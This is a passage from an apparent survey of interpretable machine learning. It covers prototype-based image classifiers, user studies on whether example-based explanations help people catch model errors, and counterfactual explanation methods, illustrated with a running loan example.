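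ProtoTree reduces the number of comparisons by arranging prototypes in a decision tree. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) places one prototype at each fork, and the photograph takes one of two branches depending on whether the part is present. The paper's bird classifier needed about 202 prototypes, and a user could follow any prediction through at most nine forks. The classifier was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet, though it started from a different network, already trained on plants and animals. Projection made almost no difference to its accuracy.

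One fork in a ProtoTree used a green leaf to distinguish a grey catbird from a black tern, because the terns in the training photographs usually had sky or water around them. Relying on the background is a poor way to identify a bird, but the prototype made this fault in the classifier easy to notice.

### Prototypes from a network trained without labels

Several prototypes for one species may also show the same part. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) measure this with a distinctiveness score. They draw a fixed-size box around the best match for each prototype of the correct species, calculate how much each pair of boxes overlaps, and subtract the average overlap from 100%. A score of zero means all the boxes coincide.

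Their own method starts with DINOv2, a vision network that Meta trained on unlabelled images and whose embeddings already distinguish parts of objects well. The method discards background patches, then divides the remaining patches for each species into groups of roughly equal size. The average embedding of each group becomes a prototype. The method then adjusts the network to improve its classification, while keeping the prototypes fixed.

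With five prototypes per species and the same DINOv2 network for every method, the results on bird photographs were:

| Method | Distinctiveness | Same part across photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 12.0% | 1.3% | 88.2% |
| ProtoPool | 89.6% | 29.3% | 89.9% |
| TesNet | 81.9% | 58.6% | 90.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 94.5% | 66.4% | 90.8% |

TesNet is an earlier variant trained to make its prototypes differ from one another. The newer method does much better than the original ProtoPNet, but ProtoPNet was designed for convolutional networks, and its heat maps scattered over the background when it was used with DINOv2. Compared with the best earlier method on each measure, the newer method gains 4.8 percentage points in distinctiveness and less than one in accuracy. Another earlier method, not included in the table, was slightly better at keeping each prototype on the same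 part, at 67.8%.

When Zhu and colleagues stopped requiring that each patch belong to one group and that groups be similar in size, accuracy fell to 9.3%. Averaging also weakens the link that projection created between prototypes and real patches. An average embedding may not match that of any real patch, so the picture a user sees is only the nearest available illustration of the prototype.

### Beyond photographs of birds

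Elhadri and colleagues searched in January 2026 for papers that cite ProtoPNet and selected 53 from leading venues. Forty-two of these concern images, and only two concern text. The survey found no agreed way to choose the number of prototypes or to evaluate the explanations, and training the same model again can produce different prototypes. None of the papers addressed the problems of safety and practical use that the survey identified.

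With text, it is also hard to decide what counts as a part. ProtoTEx, which Anubrata Das and colleagues introduced in 2022 and tested on propaganda detection, compares whole passages instead. Each prototype represents a cluster of training texts, and the model classifies a new text by its distances to these prototypes. The explanation shows the training texts closest to the most influential prototypes. Readers still have to work out which words or themes the passages share, much as users of ProtoPNet have to guess whether colour or shape produced a match.

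### Letting users remove a prototype

When a prototype exposes a fault, as the leaf did, it can be deleted by setting its weights to zero. This can damage the classifier, because the other weights were trained with that prototype in place. Retraining takes time and may bring the fault back.

In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) avoid retraining by using a method called Proto-RSet. It keeps the network and the prototypes fixed and approximates the set of all combinations of final weights that keep the training error below a chosen limit. Researchers call such a set of almost equally good models a Rashomon set. Here it is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension per prototype.

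Suppose a classifier has two prototypes with best weights of 3 and 0.5, and any pair of weights within a distance of 1 from that point is acceptable. The user can remove the second prototype, because some acceptable pairs give it a weight of 0, but not the first, because its weight never falls below 2. In the full method, the software finds acceptable weights without the unwanted prototype within seconds, or warns the user that there are none.

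To test Proto-RSet with users, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, so that the classifier learned to rely on the squares. They then asked 31 people recruited online to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. Participants removed 80.8 prototypes on average and took 33.6 minutes, while the computation took 2.1 minutes. For the same removals, computation took 93.7 minutes with an earlier method that retrains the network. Accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points with Proto-RSet and by 6.4 when the researchers set the removed prototypes' weights to zero without adjusting the others.

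The participants knew what to look for, and the coloured squares were easy to see. They would not have spotted the traces of compression in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment. Proto-RSet also leaves the convolutional network unchanged, so a prototype that appears to show a bird's head could still respond partly to a square elsewhere in the picture.

In a second test, on photographs of skin lesions, Donnelly and colleagues found that ten of the classifier's 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The tenth also seemed to focus on something irrelevant, but the software displayed a warning that no acceptable model could do without it. When they removed it anyway, accuracy dropped to 57.9%. They present the warning as protection against a harmful edit, but a dermatologist might reasonably take it as a reason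 to reject the classifier, since so much of its accuracy depends on a prototype that doesn't seem to show the disease.

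## Experiments on how people use examples and prototypes

Tests on a network can reveal that a prototype matches the wrong part of a picture, but only experiments with people can show whether users notice. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 such experiments with 950 participants, 50 in each, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The experiments covered ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, along with GradCAM and BagNet, which colour the areas of a picture that counted most towards a prediction.

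### Believing a prediction and picking the right one

In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with one prediction and its explanation, and rated how confident they were in the prediction. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and chose the one they thought was right. Someone guessing would be right 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues hid the species' names in both tasks so that participants had to judge by the explanations.

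| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right prediction picked out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly. When the model was wrong and the true species was among the other options, participants identified it 26.4% of the time with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues didn't report this test for the two prototype models, although users most need help when the model is wrong.

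HIVE attributes participants' belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, a tendency to accept whatever an explanation seems to support. This is doubtful for ProtoPNet. Participants believed 53.6% of its wrong predictions, but their scores varied so much that this can't be distinguished from a coin toss, and they believed right predictions about 20 percentage points more often. With ProtoTree the difference was only about three points. HIVE also had no condition without explanations, because the predicted class's name was hidden and the prediction alone would have told participants nothing. The experiments therefore can't show whether explanations made people more credulous than predictions alone would have.

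ProtoTree's low score in the distinction task comes from a simplified version of the model. The full tree overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants saw the model's path down to the last two forks and then decided for themselves whether each remaining prototype was present in the photograph. Their two answers led to one of four species. If they agreed with the model equally often at both forks, their score of 33.8% means they agreed about 58% of the time at each, compared with 50% for guessing. They understood decision trees, answering 86.5% of the questions about a simple one correctly, but they couldn't reliably tell which prototypes the model had detected in a photograph.

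### Similarity ratings by people and by the model

Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the part of the photograph the model had matched it to. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

The ProtoPNet result is less clear. Kim and colleagues report rank correlations of −0.25 in one task (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in the other (p = 0.12). They take the lack of a significant negative correlation as evidence of a gap between people and the model, which implies that negative values stood for agreement. But these coefficients and p-values correspond to only about ten data points, so the results are compatible with either no agreement or a moderate amount.

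Participants still valued the explanations. They said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, on average by 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and by 10.9 for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. They rated their own understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and lowered this to 3.5 once they saw their scores.

### Objections to HIVE and a second set of experiments

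*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) criticises HIVE on several grounds. HIVE covered only two part-prototype models and one set of photographs. It relied on graded ratings, which are unreliable when people disagree about what each grade means. It marked prototypes with ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can enclose part of a bird when the match was on the background. It also sorted the prototypes by class and hid their similarity scores, whereas ProtoPNet adds up scores from all of them.

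The objection to the rectangles is a good one, because participants may have been judging the wrong part of the picture. Kim and colleagues' decision to hide the scores is easier to defend, because participants who saw them could have picked the prediction with the highest total without looking at the bird.

Davoodi and colleagues compared six prototype classifiers on photographs of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk and admitted only those who passed a qualification test. In the images, they outlined the exact area with the strongest response. Participants judged whether a prototype marked a relevant part of the animal or car, whether it resembled the area it had matched, and which class the model had predicted.

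| Model | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted as similar | Model's prediction guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

The matches scored poorly for every model, even though Davoodi and colleagues chose the prototypes that had contributed most to each prediction. The percentages may be somewhat too low because participants compared two matches at a time. They could accept both, but the instructions asked for the closer one, so they could have rejected an adequate match in favor of a better one.

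The tasks behind ProtoPNet's 96.0% and its 54.5% in HIVE were very different. Davoodi and colleagues displayed the ten strongest prototypes, each with a number for its class and a score relative to the strongest. Participants could answer with the class number that came up most often with high scores, without accepting any of the resemblances. HIVE withheld the numbers and asked which prediction was right. People can evidently follow how ProtoPNet gets from its matches to a class, even while rejecting most of the matches.

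The 96.0% also applies only to photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's prediction. With ProtoPool, this held for 12% of bird photographs. ProtoPool's classes share prototypes, so the display listed three class numbers beside each prototype. Participants guessed the model's prediction correctly less than half the time.

Davoodi and colleagues found a likely reason for the poor matches when they trained TesNet to sort cats and dogs into seven groups with a single prototype for each. The model was right about 88% of the time, although the prototypes looked little like the areas they matched. It classifies a photograph of a fox correctly if the photograph is closer to the fox prototype than to the other six, even if it isn't close to any of them.

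### Similar cases with their true answers

Showing whole cases avoids the problem of judging fragments. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on incomes and professions, for half of the cases, the 26 participants saw the two most similar training cases instead of a chart of feature contributions. The display gave the classifier's prediction and the true answer for each training case.

| | Alone | With feature contributions | With two similar cases |
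|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The classifier was right on 62.5% of these cases, because the researchers had deliberately included six errors in every sixteen cases. People therefore did better with examples than they or the classifier did alone. They weren't just copying the answers of the similar cases, which would have made them right 63% of the time on incomes and 60% on professions. The improvement over working alone was statistically significant for professions (p = 0.04) but not for incomes (p = 0.07).

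Unlike the feature contributions, the examples caused no detectable drop in participants' accuracy when the classifier was wrong, and so led to less overreliance. But when participants were wrong at first and the classifier was right, they corrected their mistake somewhat less often with examples than with feature contributions. Chen and colleagues didn't test a condition that showed only the prediction, so their experiment can't show whether examples also reduce overreliance compared with no explanation.

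### Three ways to decide that the model is wrong

Participants thought aloud as they worked, and Chen and colleagues identified three ways in which they came to override a prediction.

Some participants had a strong view of the answer before they considered the explanation. One knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and ignored a prediction that seemed to contradict this. Examples made it easier for participants to use their own judgment because they appeared beside the case. In the profession task, feature contributions appeared as coloured highlights on the biography itself, and one participant complained that these made them think less.

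Other participants used what they knew about particular features to find a fault in the explanation. When the explanation gave examples, they asked whether the case resembled its neighbours and what the differences implied. People also learned from the examples. One participant first thought a biography was a psychologist's, but changed the answer to teacher after noticing that a similar biography mentioned a teaching organisation.

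The third way was to notice that the classifier was unreliable on cases of this kind. If it had been wrong about both neighbours, participants doubted its prediction for the case in front of them. Adding up the counts that Chen and colleagues report for the two tasks shows how much this mattered when the classifier was wrong:

| Classifier's record on the two similar cases | Decisions | Participant's final answer right |
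|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both | 23 | 20 (87%) |
| Wrong on one | 22 | 5 (23%) |
| Right on both | 33 | 9 (27%) |

The classifier had not misclassified both neighbours in any of the 130 decisions it got right, so this warning sign gave no false alarms. But the sign was also absent from most of the classifier's errors, and people missed about three quarters of the errors that lacked it. Seeing two correctly classified neighbours may even have reassured them.

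The loan officer couldn't use this third way with the bank's file, because the model's results match the true outcomes in all four past cases. An officer using IBM's demonstration couldn't use it either, because the demonstration doesn't show the examples' true outcomes.

The sample limits how far these findings apply. Chen and colleagues advertised on Twitter and on a large technology company's message boards. Of the 26 participants, 73% had graduate degrees and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning. Such experts may be unusually quick to see what an error on a neighbouring case implies. The researchers found no significant effect of background, but only a very large effect would be detectable in a sample this small. Thinking aloud probably also made people more attentive than they would be at work. Eleven participants preferred feature contributions, though seven of them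 had done better with examples, and 10 preferred examples.

Several people wanted to change a detail of a case and see whether the prediction changed. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, by Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, describes an interface that lets users do this with heart recordings. It shows a recording's nearest neighbours next to an editor.

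### Typical examples, contrasting examples and excuses for errors

The choice of examples also affects what people think of a classifier. In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a neural network tries to recognise what a person is drawing. Some users saw typical drawings of what they had been trying to draw. Others saw contrasting examples, which were similar drawings of other things. If the network failed to recognise someone's avocado, typical avocados would suggest that the drawing was unusual, while similar-looking pears would show what the network had confused it with.

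Typical drawings made users feel they understood the system better and raised their opinion of its abilities. Contrasting drawings didn't reliably have these effects, possibly because they exposed the system's limitations. A designer who wanted satisfied users would choose typical drawings, but contrasting drawings might be more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the system, because they show what it confuses. The experiment measured users' opinions, so it doesn't show which kind of drawing leads to better decisions.

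Examples can also make mistakes look more reasonable. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments in which a total of 349 people judged the output of a neural network. Participants who were shown similar past cases as explanations regarded the network's misclassifications as more correct. Perhaps mistaking a badly written 9 for a 4 seems forgivable when the 9 appears next to several 4s that look like it. This finding is about how people perceived the classifier, and they might not act on an error just because they find it understandable.

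### Labelled leaves

*How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (2020) reports the largest benefit. Yang, Huang and colleagues asked 33 employees of a US national laboratory to act as assistant botanists. A classifier that was right 71% of the time named the species of a leaf, and participants decided whether to follow its recommendation. In some rounds they saw only the recommendation, and in others they also saw labelled training examples, chosen to include leaves of the predicted species and nearby leaves of other species.

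The examples appeared either as photographs or as rose charts, circular diagrams of the 14 measurements that the classifier used. People relied on the classifier more appropriately with either display than with the recommendation alone. With photographs, they almost always followed or rejected the classifier correctly. Photographs improved reliance more than rose charts did, by 1.90 standard deviations, a very large difference. Only photographs clearly reduced underreliance.

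The rose charts were more faithful than the photographs, because they contained exactly the information in the classifier's calculation, while a photograph also contains details that the classifier never used. But people can compare leaves by eye, so participants could use the labelled photographs much like a field guide, identifying the leaf themselves and then checking whether the classifier agreed. This is a good way to catch errors if the user can make the comparison, but catching errors this way is little evidence that the user understood the classifier.

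Yang and colleagues also told participants after every decision whether the classifier had been right. Such feedback helps people learn when to rely on the classifier, but a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. The layout of the examples mattered less than whether they appeared as photographs or charts. With rose charts, participants found a simple grid easiest to understand but made better decisions when a tree diagram linked the examples to the case.

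### Adjusting an example towards the case

An example is less useful when it differs from the case in several ways. Property appraisers handle this by adjusting the price of a similar house for each difference. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to an AI's predictions. Its method changes the example gradually, usually one feature at a time, until it matches the case. At each step, it uses the model to estimate how much the value should change.

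In one illustration, a known house sold for $600,000. To match it to the house being valued, reducing its living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet lowers the price by $76,800, improving its condition by one grade adds $2,800, and moving it from 2.39 to 2.34 miles from the city centre adds $44,800. The adjusted price is about $571,000. A second house, adjusted in the same way, comes to about $662,000. The average of the two, weighted by similarity, is $620,000, which is the estimate for the house being valued.

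The display also shows the AI's direct prediction for that house, $504,600, and how far it undervalued the two known houses, by 7.6% and 11.3%. Because it undervalued both, a user has good reason to go above its figure. The steps can also expose odd behaviour. For example, an appraiser might ask why moving a house 80 metres should add $44,800.

Zhang and colleagues developed the method for numerical estimates, but suggest that it would work for classifiers if the class probability replaced the price. Applied to the loan model, it would explain why Q's nearest past case, D, was approved while Q was refused. D has an income of 60 and a debt of 10, which gives an approval probability of 0.88. Raising the debt to Q's 40 lowers this to 0.02, and then raising the income to Q's 90 brings it up to 0.27. The sizes of the steps depend on their order. If income changes first, the probability rises from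 0.88 to 0.99 and then falls to 0.27 when the debt changes, so the extra income appears to matter much less.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method by asking 330 people, recruited online, to estimate house prices or salaries. Each participant used one of four displays and gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. People who saw the stepwise adjustments made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than those who saw plain examples, examples with a simple formula fitted to them, or examples adjusted in a single step. Neither the formula nor the single-step adjustment was detectably better than plain examples. Two examples worked better than one, but errors rose again when the number went from three to four.

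The stepwise display didn't get significantly higher ratings for helpfulness or ease of use. In an earlier study with 25 students, some found it overwhelming and left the individual steps hidden. Five property professionals liked the approach because it resembled their own work, although one warned that the intermediate houses were hypothetical and had no market price. Every participant in the main experiment saw real examples, so its results don't isolate how much the examples helped. Zhang and colleagues also measured the size of people's errors, but didn't report separately how people did when the AI was badly wrong.

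### Why the results differ

Whether examples help people to catch errors seems to depend on what the display contains.

| Study | What people saw | True answers for the examples | Model's errors on the examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (ProtoPNet) | Matching fragments | Hidden | Hidden | People believed 53.6% of wrong predictions |
| Chen and colleagues | Two whole cases | Shown | Shown | Less overreliance than with feature contributions |
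| Yang and colleagues | Whole leaves of several species | Shown | Hidden | Almost all decisions right with photographs |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whole cases with adjustments | Shown | Shown | Smaller errors than with plain examples |

True answers are useful because they give people information about the task itself. People can learn something about a species from a labelled leaf even if the classifier is poor. A ProtoPNet match shows only that the model rated two fragments as similar, and people in Davoodi and colleagues' study rejected most of these matches. Whole cases also let people use what they already know, such as the pay for a particular occupation.

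Examples that the model misclassified help users by showing where it tends to fail. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier study by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin found examples no better than feature contributions. Wang and Yin selected only examples that the model had classified correctly, so the examples did not show participants where it tended to fail.

This explanation is plausible but untested, because the studies also differed in their tasks, their participants and the feedback they gave. A direct test would show everyone the same examples and vary only whether the true answers and the model's errors were visible. The prototype experiments are also becoming dated, because HIVE and the work by Davoodi and colleagues came before the more consistent prototypes built on DINOv2, whose matches people might accept.

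A bank would struggle to build the display that worked for Chen and colleagues. It knows whether C and D repaid their loans, but nobody knows whether A and B would have, because the bank refused them. P's closest neighbours include both A and B, so the officer would see that the bank refused them but would have no evidence that it was right to.

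## Finding the smallest change that alters a decision

Unlike the past cases, a counterfactual explanation can show P that an income of just over 50, instead of 40, would have been enough to get the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using such statements to explain automated decisions without describing a model's internal workings. Ideally, the explanation gives the smallest change to some of the input values that would have produced a different score if the others had stayed the same.

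### The objective

Training adjusts a model to fit the data. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse. They hold the model fixed and adjust the input until the output matches a chosen target. For an original input x, they look for the input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input.
- y′ is the target output.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the original input and the changed one.
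- λ is a positive number that sets how much missing the target counts compared with distance.

If λ is small, the best solution to the minimization problem leaves the input almost unchanged and misses the target. The method therefore solves the problem, raises λ and solves it again, until the output is close enough to the target. Suppose that the target for P is an approval probability of 0.51, only income can change, and each extra 10 of income adds 1 to the distance.

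| λ | Income that minimises the objective | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.0 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 46.2 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 49.6 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 50.3 | 0.51 |

The target also matters. If it were 1 instead of 0.51, raising λ would push P's income far above 50, even though the classifier approves anyone whose probability is over 0.5.

For a neural network, software minimises the objective by changing the input in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the objective fastest. This can end at an input that is better than those close to it but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random inputs and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

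### Measuring the size of a change

A change of 10 in income may be ordinary where a change of 10 in debt is rare, so the distance needs a scale for each feature. Wachter and colleagues suggest the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median gap between the cases and their own median. The four incomes on file are 30, 35, 50 and 60, with a median of 42.5. The gaps are 12.5, 7.5, 7.5 and 17.5, and their median is 10. A few extreme cases affect this figure less than they would affect a standard deviation. For the loan model, the distance is

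d = (change in income / MAD of income) + (change in debt / MAD of debt)

where both changes count as positive. Four cases are too few for reliable scales, so suppose that the bank uses all its customers and gets a MAD of 10 for income and 5 for debt. Raising P's income to just over 50 then costs 10/10 = 1, and cutting the debt to just under 10 costs 5/5 = 1. A mixture, such as an income of 45 and a debt of 12.5, costs the same. If incomes varied more and their MAD were 12, the income change would cost only 0.83 and become the cheaper one. The explanation would then name income, although neither P nor the classifier had changed.

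Adding up absolute differences tends to produce sparse counterfactuals, which change only a few features, because the whole change goes into the feature that can alter the decision with the least added distance. Squaring the differences tends to spread the change over several features, because halving a change cuts its squared term to a quarter. With MADs of 12 and 5, squaring each term would give P an income of about 46 and a debt of about 13. Wachter and colleagues prefer absolute differences because people can understand a short list of changes more easily.

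### Law students with fractional races

They illustrate the choice of distance with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades. It uses a student's earlier grade-point average (GPA), the score in the law school entrance exam (LSAT), and race, which the data record as 0 for white and 1 for black. The network returns a number rather than a class, but the search works in the same way. The target was 0, the average grade. One black student with a GPA of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 28.0 had a predicted grade of −0.77. Three distance functions gave these counterfactuals:

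| Distance | Race can be any number | Race must be 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | GPA 3.5, LSAT 28.1, race −0.3 | GPA 5.3, LSAT 28.9, race 0 |
| Squared differences divided by standard deviation | GPA 3.5, LSAT 39.8, race 0.4 | GPA 3.4, LSAT 33.4, race 0 |
| Absolute differences divided by MAD | GPA 3.3, LSAT 34.4, race 0.1 | GPA 3.3, LSAT 33.5, race 0 |

The first distance counts a one-point change in GPA the same as a one-point change in exam score, although GPAs vary much less. The counterfactual for one student therefore barely changes the exam score but gives a GPA of 5.3, on a scale that usually ends at 4. For another student, the GPA is 8.4. Scaling the features solves this problem, and the MAD version leaves the GPA unchanged.

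None of the distance functions in the table rules out a race of −0.3 or 0.4, because they measure only how far a value has moved, not whether it is valid. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then keep the closer result. This becomes slow with many such features, since ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations. With race restricted to 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for both black students in the sample changed their race to white, while those for the three white students left race unchanged. These results show that the network uses race, which was harder to see with fractional values.

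### Adversarial examples and unrealistic inputs

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier misclassify it. DeepFool, a well-known attack, looks for the smallest change to a picture that alters its class. Wachter and colleagues recognise such a change as a counterfactual. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods for finding counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derive limits on how far apart the two kinds of solution can be.

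Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, agrees that the same optimisation can produce both counterfactuals and adversarial examples, but argues that they differ. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas the new prediction for a counterfactual may well be right. A counterfactual must also be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example can be further away. In the paper's loan example, an applicant could cheat by reporting two more pets than they own, and the model would then approve the loan although nothing about the applicant had changed.

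The objective favours inputs that are close to the original and produce the desired output, but it doesn't require them to be realistic. A classifier gives an output for every possible input, though its training data cover only a small part of them. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and most combinations of those numbers look nothing like what a camera would record. The nearest input with a different class may therefore lie just outside the range of real photographs.

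Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist so close to real images. Freiesleben reviews several explanations, including decision boundaries that tilt close to the data and patterns that predict the class well but that people don't use. If the second explanation is right, an adversarial change that looks meaningless to people may still show a pattern the classifier relies on.

Tabular data has the same problem. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, trained a random forest of three trees on two crescent-shaped groups of points. The forest classified 98% of the test cases correctly, but it assigned a small region near one case to the opposite class, even though the region contained no training data from that class. A search for the nearest change could easily end in that region. Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual justified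 if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case of the same class without crossing the decision boundary.

This criterion detects results in isolated pockets, but not results that are far from every customer on file. For Q, the MAD distance gives an income of just over 100 or a debt of just under 35, the same changes as for P. Both results are justified, because a straight line from either one to past case D stays on the approved side, but both are far from every customer on file.

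### Several alternatives at once

P may be unable to earn more but able to repay some debt, so a single counterfactual can easily name the wrong feature. DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, searches for several counterfactuals together. It minimises

average penalty for missing the target + λ₁ × average distance from the original − λ₂ × diversity

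DiCE measures diversity as the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the counterfactuals. MMD-critic uses a similar term to avoid selecting near-copies. The similarity of two counterfactuals is 1 / (1 + distance), and for a pair the determinant is 1 − similarity². P's two simplest options, more income or less debt, differ by one MAD in each feature. DiCE averages the differences over features, so the distance between these options is 1, their similarity is 0.5 and their diversity is 0.75. Two options 0.1 apart would have a diversity of 0.17.

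DiCE also changes the penalty so that it falls to zero once the probability is safely above 0.5, which avoids pushing the search towards 1. For categories such as occupation, it counts any change as a distance of 1. This avoids dividing by the MAD, which is zero whenever more than half the cases share a value.

In tests on four datasets, DiCE's counterfactuals were more varied than those from versions without the diversity term, but generally further from the original input. An optional final step improves sparsity by restoring slightly changed features to their original values, as long as the counterfactual's predicted class stays the same. DiCE needs the model's gradients, which show how the output responds to each feature, and a random forest doesn't provide these.

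### Features that cannot change

A varied set of counterfactuals may still contain nothing an applicant can use. For one borrower who was predicted to default, DiCE produced four alternatives. All four had a better loan grade, which the lender assigns, and one also had a credit history three years shorter.

Mothilal and colleagues let users fix a feature or limit its range. For features that can change in only one direction, they filter the results afterwards, removing any in which a person's education falls, or rises without the person getting older. More than a third of the counterfactuals that changed education broke these rules, and almost half did among people with advanced degrees. Filtering is simple but wastes the time the software took to find the discarded results. It also covers only the links between features that someone has written down, whereas working out every consequence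 of an action would require a causal model.

Constraints may push the nearest counterfactual further away or eliminate it, but they can't bring it closer. If P can't reduce the debt and can't earn more than 45, no change P can make will produce an approval. Knowing this is more useful to P than a suggestion P can't follow, but the bank would need another way to explain the refusal.

### Paths through past cases

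Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, object that even a realistic end point may be out of reach. An unskilled applicant might need training before a higher salary becomes possible. FACE therefore selects an actual past case as the counterfactual, and looks for a route to it through regions where there are many other cases:

1. It connects every pair of cases within a chosen distance of each other, except where the change between them is impossible.
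2. It gives each connection a cost, which is its length multiplied by −log(density), where density is an estimate of how common cases are at the midpoint.
3. It keeps as possible destinations the cases whose probability of the desired class and whose density are above chosen thresholds.
4. It finds the cheapest route to a destination with a standard shortest-path algorithm.

A step through a region with a density of 0.05 has more than four times the weight of an equally long step where the density is 0.5.

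For the loan cases, we can ignore density, connect cases up to 1.5 apart on the scales used for nearest neighbours, and require an approval probability of 0.75. Past case C is 1.4 from P but has a probability of only 0.73. D has a probability of 0.88 and is 1.0 from C, so the route goes from P through C to D. P's counterfactual is then an income of 60 and a debt of 10, which changes both features and has a MAD distance of 3, three times that of the closest counterfactual. The nearest case to Q is 6.7 away, so Q has no connections and FACE gives no counterfactual, which at least shows that the bank has no comparable customers.

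C and D are different people, and their records don't show that anyone ever moved from C's position to D's, so the data don't fully support the word "path". Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on artificial data and handwritten digits and left the comparison with real changes over time for future work.

FACE also needs a lot of memory. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) notes that one common implementation stores a value for every pair of cases, so the paper's experiments used only a fraction of the data. For the 10,459 applications in IBM's loan demonstration, the implementation would store about 109 million values.

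### Guidance from class prototypes

Suppose a model values a house below £500,000, and adding bedrooms alone takes it above that figure. The result would be a house with many bedrooms but the floor area of a cheaper one. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, use this example to argue that a counterfactual should resemble real members of its new class. They add a term to the objective:

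θ × (distance from the changed input to a prototype of the new class)²

θ sets the strength of the pull toward the prototype, which is the average embedding of the nearest cases that the model places in the new class. If there is no network to supply embeddings, the method uses one nearby case from that class instead, which it finds with the same kind of search tree used to compute the trust score.

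For P, the nearest approved case is C, with an income of 50 and a debt of 10. By the MAD distance alone, raising income, reducing debt and any mixture of the two were equally good ways to reach the boundary. With a weak pull towards C, the best point on the boundary is an income of 45 and a debt of 12.5, so P must change two features instead of one. A stronger pull would move the result past the boundary, closer to C.

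Van Looveren and Klaise observed the same loss of sparsity on handwritten digits and on breast cancer data with 30 features, but the search was faster because the prototype gave it a direction. On the cancer data, the average time fell from 2.68 to 0.35 seconds. The results also resembled the new class more closely, as measured with autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. These measures only stand in for human judgement, and nobody in the study rated the explanations.

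### Comparisons on the same data

*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets, using the same models and measures for each. The comparison did not include FACE. No method was best at everything. The original method of Wachter and colleagues took less than a second and produced close counterfactuals, though some lay where data were sparse. DiCE and the prototype method changed the fewest features, but DiCE's results were less realistic than those of methods that model the distribution of the data, such as PPCEF.

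The prototype method was also the slowest in its group, at an average of 474 seconds. Van Looveren and Klaise measured their reported speed-up against versions of their own method without the prototype term, so the two results are consistent.

PPCEF's high score for realism should be treated with some caution. PPCEF uses a normalizing flow, a type of density model, to find likely inputs, and Furman and colleagues used another normalizing flow to measure how likely each result was. Two of these researchers also helped develop PPCEF.

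*Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compared eight algorithms on 140 datasets. Methods that produced more diverse counterfactuals often produced less realistic ones, especially where features were strongly related, because changing one feature freely breaks its usual relationship with the others. Methods that changed fewer features tended to stay closer to the original input. A bank therefore has to decide which property matters most to its applicants before it chooses a method.

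### Realistic changes to images

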